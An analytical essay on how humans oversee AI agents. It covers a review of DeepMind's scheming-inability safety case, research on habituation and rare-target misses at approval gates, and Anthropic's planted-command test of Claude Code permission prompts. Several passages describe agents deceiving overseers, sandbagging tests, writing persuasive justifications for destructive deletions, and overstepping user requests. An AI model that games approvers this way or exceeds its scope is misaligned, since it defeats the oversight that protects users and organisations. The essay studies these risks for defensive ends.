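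*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months, with six people each working roughly one day a week for three months. The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then examined what the main claim covered, checked the logic of each step, worked out ways the model could cause harm, and looked up the literature DeepMind cited. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against important parts of the safety case.

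Several of the reviewers' concerns were about what the safety case applied to. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to adopt their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that turn a language model into an agent. Nor could they establish whether anybody had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model.

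The most important objection was to DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled. DeepMind inferred that a model under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. It described its support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that appealed to experience, with no worked examples or formal threat modelling.

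They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the company over $460 million. Nobody involved was hiding anything, and both changes passed ordinary controls.

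The CrowdStrike outage is a much better example than Knight Capital. Its losses in the UK alone were estimated at $2 billion or more, which is above the reviewers' threshold, while Knight Capital's loss was less than half that threshold. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that colleagues would notice a person preparing such a change on purpose. Still, the CrowdStrike outage shows that one approved change can do severe damage without any skill at deception, and the safety case needed to address that.

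The reviewers judged the test results more favourably, accepting them as moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on these particular tasks. But they considered the results weak support for the claim that the model lacked the abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

A DeepMind researcher had explained the intended meaning of the main claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. The review's main text reports no reply. In its safety case, DeepMind had listed several possible objections but maintained that the conclusion would hold in the near future. The reviewers praised the safety case for being unusually explicit and said that its shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

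### How much of the effort was necessary

Four person-months is about 80 working days, so an approver who spent one full day on the same document would spend a little over 1% of that time. Figures for how long people ordinarily spend on a safety case before signing it are hard to find, but few organisations could spare 80 days for every approval, and QinetiQ signed the Nimrod case without reading it.

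However, much of the benefit seems to have come early. The six reviewers reported that their combined doubts from the first reading already included many of their later findings. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. A few significant early doubts got no further attention in the following weeks. One was that the argument treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, although the ability may be partial.

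The reviewers write that with closer contact they might have rejected the document quickly on the grounds they found early and asked for the missing information. This suggests a quicker arrangement for ordinary approvals, in which several experienced people read the case separately for a day and compare their doubts before anyone discusses it with its authors. The reviewers had studied a method for analysing arguments shortly before their first reading, so people without that preparation might find fewer problems.

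Their findings can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody knew beforehand which defects the safety case contained. They also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and did not review a case known to be sound in the same way. They might have raised some of the same objections to any safety case for a new technology.

### Reading for confirmation and reading for doubt

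The reviewers adopted that hostile aim to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The writer of a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that this bias is likely when an organisation treats the case as paperwork and produces it after the design is finished. By then, the engineers need a document that supports a decision they have already made.

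Interviews give some idea of how practitioners guard against this. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years' experience in system assurance. An assurance case has the same form as a safety case but can also deal with other properties, such as security. All 19 had used some form of review, nine had used checklists, and twelve had used "defeaters", which are explicit reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence.

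Only five participants described checking the argument step by step to see whether each set of premises supports its conclusion. They usually contrasted this with reviews that looked at spelling, notation or style. Others may have done the same without mentioning it, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts. But the difference matters to anyone who relies on a record that a review took place. One participant said his field puts "probably more store than I'm comfortable with" in peer review.

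The notation engineers use to write the argument may also contribute to the bias. Goal Structuring Notation, a common one, is a diagram that connects a claim at the top to supporting claims and evidence below, so the writer starts from "the system is safe" and looks for support. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) tested whether the choice of notation influences the structure of the argument. He later cited the experiment as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias. The experiment was about how people write arguments, so it does not show that readers of these diagrams miss more flaws.

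In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Hobbs describes the safety cases for an operating system made by his employer, BlackBerry QNX. The company prepared six between 2010 and 2016, and all of them satisfied the outside auditors. For the next one, in 2018, it asked engineers to record every reason to think the system unsafe, and then tried to eliminate each one. The engineers could doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

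This exposed more than twenty problems that the company had missed. It could fix some immediately, but others took longer and led to 13 formal requests to the certification body, each with a plan for correcting the problem.

Programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, the company asked whether they followed this rule, and both their answers and an audit of random samples indicated that they did. In 2018 it instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when they had not. Some programmers said that people did not always publish new results after revising a change and resubmitting it. They had worried about this for some time but had never thought it serious enough to report.

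Hobbs's account comes from the company itself and has no comparison group. Engineers who took a fresh look at the same product might have found some of the problems by any method, and he does not say how many already existed when the auditors accepted the earlier cases. Most of the doubts turned out to be unfounded, and investigating them took time. Diemert and colleagues' participants said it is never clear when to stop looking for further doubts.

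The result agrees with the code-review experiment in which an instruction to look for security problems tripled the share of reviewers who found one. But the code those reviewers read contained the defect. At BlackBerry QNX, the programmers knew things that were missing from the safety case, and an auditor could have read it many times without learning about them.

### How little is known about whether safety cases work

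Nobody in these studies planted defects in a safety case and counted how many approvers rejected it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue in *Safety Cases* that, more broadly, research on safety cases has produced many notations, tools and methods but hardly any tests of whether the practice makes systems safer. The most relevant study they found relied on a literature review and interviews. They describe reports from successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

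Habli and colleagues also explain that better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and no manager will pay for a second version of an expensive project just to have a comparison. Most other safety activities are equally untested. They therefore reject the conclusion that safety cases do not work, and would prefer to ask whether safety cases do more good than other ways of spending the same money.

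Their caution is justified, partly because a safety case may be useful even if the approver reads it badly. Engineers who have to write down why a system is safe may come to understand it better and correct faults before anyone reviews the document. Habli and colleagues mention this possibility and add that it might not happen if software wrote the safety case.

### When the planner writes the argument

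An engineer who writes a justification for a deletion has to think about it. If an AI agent writes the justification for its own plan, the approver may be the first person to consider the deletion, and she starts with a finished argument for going ahead.

Suppose an agent now runs the Sunday cleanup and sends this with its request: "None of the 412 folders has been opened by an employee in the past year. All owners have been notified. A 30-day archive allows recovery. Deletion will free 3.1 terabytes." All four sentences are accurate, and together they suggest that the risks have been considered. As with the administrator's safety case, the approver can confirm every sentence and still approve the deletion of the payroll folder, and checking the sentences more carefully would only make her more confident.

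Greenwell and colleagues' list of common faults in safety arguments includes omitting key evidence and the diversionary argument, which contains so much irrelevant material that the reader may not notice how weakly it supports the main claim. A language model can produce pages of such material in seconds, whereas a person has to work to produce it. The researchers left deliberate deception off the list because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain it. BAE Systems' conduct at the handover meetings casts doubt on that assumption even for arguments made by people, and DeepMind's safety case exists because a model might deceive its overseers.

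The numbers from these studies cannot be used to predict how many bad plans an approver would catch. A safety case covers a whole system over years of use, while a plan may need only a few sentences of justification, which the approver can often compare with a preview. That should make a plan easier to review, but omissions are still hard to notice, because that difficulty does not depend on the length of the argument.

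*Safety Case Development*, a paper on how engineers write these documents, notes that a few key people usually know the system in depth, and that the assumptions behind their decisions are often missing from the safety case. A planner that works from files and logs has even less access to that knowledge. In the cleanup example, the approver would do better to ask the finance department which programs use its folders than to ask the agent for a fuller explanation.

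## Why repeated warnings and rare dangers are missed

After forty harmless Sunday lists, the administrator may no longer think about what is on them carefully enough to ask the finance department about a folder. The message may be so familiar that she doesn't read it (habituation). She may read it but want very strong evidence before she rejects a list, because harmful ones have been rare. Or she may trust the program that compiled the list (automation bias).

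Forty weeks of the same job strengthen all of these tendencies at once, so we can't tell from her mistake in the forty-first week which of them caused it. Researchers can separate them in experiments, and the difference matters for preventing the next mistake. For example, a new message layout may get her to read again, but harmful lists would still be just as rare.

### Dialogs that resemble licence agreements

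In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, varying its wording and presentation in twelve combinations. Fewer people consented when the request was polite or when the button text indicated that the decision was voluntary. This contradicts findings in social psychology.

Böhme and Köpsell think that politeness helped a little, but that a stronger effect outweighed it. The more the dialog looked like an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text that many programs make people accept before continuing, the more blindly people accepted it. The researchers used answering time and visits to the online help to tell considered answers from automatic ones.

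An approver may therefore carry over a habit of accepting from other software and approve the first request at a new gate without reading it. The experiment varied the dialog but not people's earlier experience, so the claim that licence agreements taught them this habit is a presumption. Consenting was also not necessarily a mistake, so the results don't provide a catch rate.

### Attention to Android permissions, and understanding of them

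*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied a screen that works much like an approval gate. Before a user installed an app, Android phones listed the permissions the app requested, such as access to contacts or text messages, and the user could accept them all or cancel.

In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions during their last installation. People may overstate their caution, so the researchers also watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones, then asked what had been on the page they had just passed. Of the 24 people they counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew the page listed them, and ten did not know the list existed.

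Three people in the middle group said they used to look but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings at the time, and one participant had gradually stopped worrying about location tracking because so many apps requested it. These recollections fit habituation well, though they come from very few people. It is a poorer explanation for those who had never noticed the list. Two of them thought the page contained legal terms, which suggests the same carry-over from licence agreements.

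Many people also misunderstood what the permissions allowed. In the survey, 302 people each answered three questions about particular permissions, and eight got all three right. Only 21% of the answers were completely correct. The marking was strict, since people had to choose every correct option and no wrong ones, but some errors were serious. One permission, shown under the large heading "Services that cost you money", let an app make phone calls. Almost as many people thought it allowed credit card purchases (32%) as knew it allowed calls (35%).

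Respondents who said they had looked at permissions answered correctly 30% of the time. If 17.5% of users read the list and understand 30% of it, users read and fully understand about 5% of the permissions they accept. If everyone read the list and understood as much as the average respondent, that figure would rise to 21%. Overcoming habituation would help considerably, but by this standard people would still not fully understand about four fifths of the permissions they accepted.

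### Browser warnings that most people heeded

People still heed some messages they have seen before. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded responses to 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Some warned of malicious software or of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords. Others appeared when the browser could not verify the security certificate that is supposed to prove a site's identity. The table shows how often people continued despite the warnings.

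| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Continuing past a warning is a mistake only if the warning is correct. The warnings about malicious software and phishing were nearly always correct, so people's catch rate was roughly 77% to 93%. Certificate warnings often have a harmless cause, such as a badly configured server, so an unknown share of the people who ignored them were right to do so.

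This is good evidence that ordinary users will heed an interruption that is usually justified. But most approval gates are more like the certificate warning, or are justified even less often. Almost every malware warning concerned a real danger, whereas only 20 of the 10,000 requests the approver faced in the earlier example were harmful.

The gap between how often Firefox and Chrome users continued past certificate warnings overstates the effect of the warnings' design. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and continued to another nine times would count as continuing 50% of the time in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let anyone bypass the warning on certain important sites. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

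Requiring extra clicks seems to have done little to stop people from bypassing browser security warnings. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Of the people who made the first two clicks needed to bypass Firefox's certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and that further clicks rarely change their minds. If so, a second "Are you sure?" will rarely stop an approver who has already decided to run a plan.

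Chrome users also showed signs of habituation. Untrusted issuers, the most common certificate error, caused 56% of certificate warnings. Users continued past 82% of these warnings, and about half of them decided within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18% of warnings. Users continued past 57% of these, and half took up to 2.7 seconds. However, frequency may not be the only reason for the difference, because an expired certificate may surprise people who know the site, while an untrusted issuer causes the warning on every visit.

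People were also more likely to ignore a warning they didn't believe. The share of Chrome users who ignored the malware warning varied between 11% and 25% from week to week, although the warning's design stayed the same. Akhawe and Felt think this was partly because well-known sites sometimes loaded an advertisement from a malicious source, and visitors who trusted the site didn't believe the warning.

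### Missing what seldom appears

People overlook rare objects more often than common ones, even in pictures they have never seen before, which habituation can't easily explain. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also answered "no" much faster when tools were rare. In a later experiment with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people missed 20% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 46% when 2% did.

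These searchers had as much time as they wanted. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such tasks with older vigilance experiments, in which people had to notice a brief signal. An X-ray image stays on view until the examiner moves on, as does a request at an approval gate.

One explanation comes from signal detection theory, in which an approver rejects a request if the evidence of danger is above her threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both her catch rate and her false rejection rate without changing her sensitivity, d′. The two equally sensitive approvers in the earlier example, who caught 80% and 50% of harmful requests, could be the same person before and after she raised her threshold because harmful requests had become rare.

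Raising the threshold can even be the right response. To minimise the total cost of her mistakes, she should reject a request only if the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one:

threshold = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half of the requests are harmful and 99 when 1% are. The table shows what the standard version of the theory predicts for an approver with a d′ of 1.88 who reviews 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

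| Threshold | Catch rate | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 17 | about 1,720 | about 1,740 |
| 99 | 7% | 93 | 4 | 97 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An approver who counts all mistakes equally can thus barely do better than approving everything. For destructive operations, she should give more weight to wrongly approving a harmful request. If deleting the wrong database is 99 times as bad as delaying a harmless job, the best threshold at a base rate of 1% is 1, and she should accept about 1,720 false rejections. In practice, she hears at once from colleagues whose harmless jobs she has blocked but may never learn about a harmful request she approved, which gives her a strong incentive to set the threshold too high.

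Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one averaged 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not differ reliably (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The threshold almost certainly rises when targets are rare, but the true increase may be smaller than this estimate, because small studies tended to report more extreme results and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

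Hurrying does not fully explain the misses. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. People were more willing to report a target than when targets were rare, and they raised more false alarms. But they did not answer "yes" any faster, even though they now gave that answer very often.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention instead. In their study, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Lapses surely contribute, but they should also lower measured sensitivity. If the approver who catches 80% of dangerous requests and wrongly rejects 15% of safe ones starts approving half of all requests without looking, her rates fall to 40% and 7.5%, and her d′ drops from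 1.88 to about 1.2. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop in sensitivity across the studies they combined, so lapses are unlikely to be the main cause in most of those studies.

People also look directly at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Caruso and colleagues describe a model in which a second threshold determines how long a person searches before giving up. When dangerous folders are rare, an approver reading through a list of 412 folders would stop earlier and be more likely to miss a dangerous one near the end.

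### Trained screeners and attempted remedies

Professional training does not solve the problem. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far the threshold shifted. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found that airport screeners also miss rare targets (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013).

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which screeners searched five sets of X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected them better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. The magazine credits sharper eyesight, but Caruso and colleagues attribute the benefit of periods with frequent targets to a lower threshold for reporting a target, which usually also means more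 false alarms.

Most other remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several that researchers tried in one series of experiments, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. The second searcher's failure is another reason to doubt that an additional approver will catch what the first one misses.

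Feedback alone can make people more likely to miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold for reporting a target rose further when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, presumably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that no target had been there. Approvers rarely get such immediate feedback, so the experiments may overstate their problem, but seeing approved jobs finish without complaint may have the same effect. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as belonging to the rare category.

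A more practical idea is to plant known targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people searching for a letter T among Ls missed fewer targets when the task included planted ones with feedback. When people had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it was planted. An administrator who practises on planted database deletions may therefore get no better at spotting a shortened backup period. Planting targets also may not improve on existing safeguards. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

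A particular danger can also be rare even when faults in general are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players had to look for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. They may have missed the rarest items because they knew them less well. An approver may likewise reject faulty plans every week without ever having seen one that deletes the backups.

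### Trust in the machine that proposes the plan

Automation bias can also make an approver overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it. A closely related problem is complacency, which means checking a machine less because it has worked well so far. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

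Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. They also cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but code can pass its tests and still do damage, as Atlassian's deletion script did.

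This shows how people work, not how many harmful proposals they miss, so it is weaker evidence than the search experiments. Some field data also point the other way. At the company He and colleagues studied, for example, reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written code. Trust in AI may vary a great deal between workplaces, and between a colleague's AI-written code and the output of a reviewer's own agent.

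### What each cause predicts at an approval gate

| Cause | Catch rate should fall when | Sensitivity should | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | the approver has seen many similar requests | fall | fewer requests, or ones that look different |
| Rare harm | harmful requests become a smaller share of the total | stay about the same | a higher share of harmful or planted requests |
| Automation bias | the approver trusts the proposer more | fall if she checks less | forming her own view before she sees the proposal |

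An approver who habituates to an agent's prompts would catch a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than at its start. If she already knows that such commands are rare, she could miss more of them from the beginning. Automation bias should make her miss more in an agent's plan than in an identical plan from a colleague she trusts less.

Researchers could test these predictions by changing one condition at a time. They could give two groups the same number of requests from the same agent, with 2% of the requests harmful for one group and 20% for the other. They could then end both sets with an identical harmful request and compare how many people in each group catch it. To test for automation bias, they could keep the requests the same and change only the name of the proposer.

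Filtering out harmless requests before they reach the approver should reduce habituation and make rare dangers easier to catch, because the approver sees fewer requests and a larger share of them deserve rejection. It would not reduce misplaced trust, and might increase it if the approver believes the filter has already removed the dangerous requests.

### Whether AI agents push people out of the loop

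Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an agent's work stop paying close attention, lose practice in the work itself, and are then least able to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may use approvals to train their agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

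Their paper reports no new experiment, and the findings on warnings and rare targets support only part of its argument. People do stop reading frequent prompts, and they do miss rare dangers. But in the search experiments, they missed rare targets because their threshold for reporting one had risen, not because they had lost the ability to detect them, and a short run of frequent targets lowered the threshold again. Short experiments can neither confirm nor rule out a loss of skill over months or years. The browser data also suggest that people can stay engaged with warnings when the interruptions are usually justified.

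Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose fit the evidence well. One is to plant known errors in an agent's output and give the overseer a break, a different task or more training if she misses them. This would measure the share of errors she catches and might also increase it. Another is to have her record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

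A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more damage, because a better agent may make fewer harmful requests. Suppose that 2% of an agent's 10,000 requests are harmful and the approver catches 80% of them, so 40 pass. If only 0.2% of a better agent's requests are harmful and the catch rate falls to 50%, ten pass. Even if the approver caught none, only 20 would pass. But if the organisation responds by giving the better agent five times as much work, 50 harmful requests pass at the 50% catch rate, which is more than the original 40.

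## Permission prompts in a coding agent: the test with 1,053 people

Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts shown to users of its coding agent, Claude Code, and measured how often the users caught them. It published the result in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check called auto mode would become the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

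In auto mode, the user is no longer prompted for every action. Instead, a language model acts as a classifier and decides whether an action may run, using a list of things to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. According to Anthropic's technical description from March, reading files and editing inside the project folder skip this check. For every other action, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged.

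The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not use them to get a command approved. When Anthropic tried including them along with the output of earlier commands, the classifier was worse at catching agents that had overstepped their instructions. An agent's explanation had helped persuade Grigorev to let `terraform destroy` run.

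### One planted command per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment created only for that purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

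The testers rejected the planted command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were caught by both (143 − 6) and 110 by neither (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
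|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many sessions, chance has little effect on the testers' overall catch rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%.

The table also suggests how much a person would add as a second check after auto mode. In the notation used for two approvers, auto mode misses a share m = 116/1,053, or 11.0%, of the dangerous commands, and the testers miss a share q = 110/116, or 95%, of those. Together they let through 10.4% of the dangerous commands, hardly fewer than auto mode alone. If their misses had been statistically independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands, not six. The gap is larger than chance would normally produce, so the commands auto mode missed were probably harder for people too.

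The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, which makes it unlikely that the later commands were harder. Habituation and a rising threshold both predict this kind of decline.

A third possibility is that the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt were less careful than the others from the start, since someone who approves without reading gets through more prompts than someone who stops at each one. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the planted command, or whether it accounted for such differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the test can't show whether any individual's catch rate fell.

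### How far the 13.6% applies to real users

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product, and it gains if people accept the change. Agents that don't stop for approval work for longer, and Anthropic reports in the same announcement that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more change sets. The company also chose what counted as a dangerous command. It calls the participants professional testers in the text but developers in the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The difference matters because a tester who does not write code for a living may read a command and still not know what it would delete.

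The testers had no stake in the code either, which may have made them more willing to approve commands. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester might likewise have approved the planted command after reading it and realizing it could only damage a vendor's practice system, but would still be counted in Anthropic's figures as having missed the danger.

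On the other hand, paid participants who know someone is evaluating them have a reason to look diligent. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous" and replaced a prompt that belonged to the task, so they may have stood out more than a real mistake would.

Many real mistakes don't stand out. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may only have meant the copies on her own machine. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

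The user knows what she meant by such a request, though, which gives her an advantage over the testers and the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to it. A user who reads the command is less likely to misjudge the scope of her own request. A planted command unrelated to the task tests whether she reads commands at all, without letting her use this knowledge.

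The average also doesn't show how the misses are distributed among people. One tester in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none, or all of them may have read about one prompt in seven. An organisation could address the first problem by choosing its approvers well, but not the second. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would show which happened, but it would also make danger less rare and might put the testers on their guard.

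Most importantly, Anthropic does not report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected, so their sensitivity, d′, could have almost any value. If they rejected 0.5% of harmless prompts, d′ would be about 1.5. If they rejected 3%, it would be about 0.8, well below the 1.88 of the approvers in the earlier example. If they rejected 13.6%, it would be zero, meaning the danger made no difference to their decisions.

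In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. If these rates held for the 10,000 requests in the earlier example, the classifier would stop about 17 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly block about 40 others, while people with the testers' catch rate would stop about three of the 20.

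If real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59%. The test is therefore good evidence that people who approve a stream of prompts in a coding agent can miss most of the obviously dangerous ones, though it is only a rough guide to the share a developer would miss on a system she is responsible for.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

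Anthropic also reports that, outside the test, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. But when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, thirteen times the rejection rate for single prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

But a plan gives the user more to object to than a single command does. Suppose she has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, the same as for a single command. The chance that she objects to at least one of 16 steps is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users could therefore reject plans at the observed rate without reading any step more closely than they read a permission prompt.

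Reviewers may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers worked. The developers described drafting plans with the agent over several rounds. They asked why it proposed two classes or a certain folder layout, and one wrote part of the code himself when the plan kept missing the point. For someone who works like this, rejecting a plan is a normal way to get the next draft.

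A user must understand the proposed approach to want a different one, so the 39% probably does reflect more engagement than most permission prompts get. But she can often understand the approach from the first few lines. She may send back a plan because she prefers another database library and never notice that step 14 deletes the old backups. If the next draft uses her library and keeps step 14, she may well approve it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If records made this distinction, a count of objections to particular steps would be a better measure of scrutiny.

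Like the approval rate for single prompts, the 39% is weak evidence of the catch rate. To measure the catch rate, researchers would have to add a harmful step to otherwise acceptable plans and count how many users object to it.

### Permissions that remove the prompt

Many users have set up Claude Code to skip at least some permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses all permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

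Some of the rules are much broader than they look. A user who is tired of approving Python scripts can allow every command that starts with "python". But a Python script can delete files, change a database or run any other program, so the rule permits nearly everything. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have broad rules like the Python one. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who have written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost half of users have in effect switched off approval for shell commands. Otherwise, about a quarter have.

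A harmful action that matches a standing rule runs without a prompt, so the user can't catch it by reading her other prompts carefully. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so the classifier checks commands that a user in manual mode might never see.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A language model rated how harmful the agent's actions were, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Deleting rows from a production database that customers depend on would score 7 for harm.

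Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it examined, but does not give the number of sessions.

This comparison is much weaker than the experiment, because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Anthropic advises people to review important production changes personally. Users who follow this advice will do their riskiest work in manual mode, where a mistake is more likely to reach a production database. Those sessions could involve more serious harm even if people were better reviewers than the classifier. A bias in the other direction is also possible, since cautious people may prefer manual mode for everything.

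The reported shares also cover only flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which involved serious unintended harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as reported. This could happen if, for example, the systems flagged many auto mode sessions in which the classifier had already blocked the dangerous action. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the rate of harm among all sessions.

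A standing rule could have let some of the harmful actions in manual mode run without a prompt, so a person did not necessarily approve each one. If so, the comparison may partly reflect the damage done by broad rules. That damage is a real problem with manual mode as people use it, but it does not show how well they review.

### The advice on production changes

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approved every action carefully. Auto mode was not meant to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In its August announcement, Anthropic reports much better results for auto mode than for people, but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

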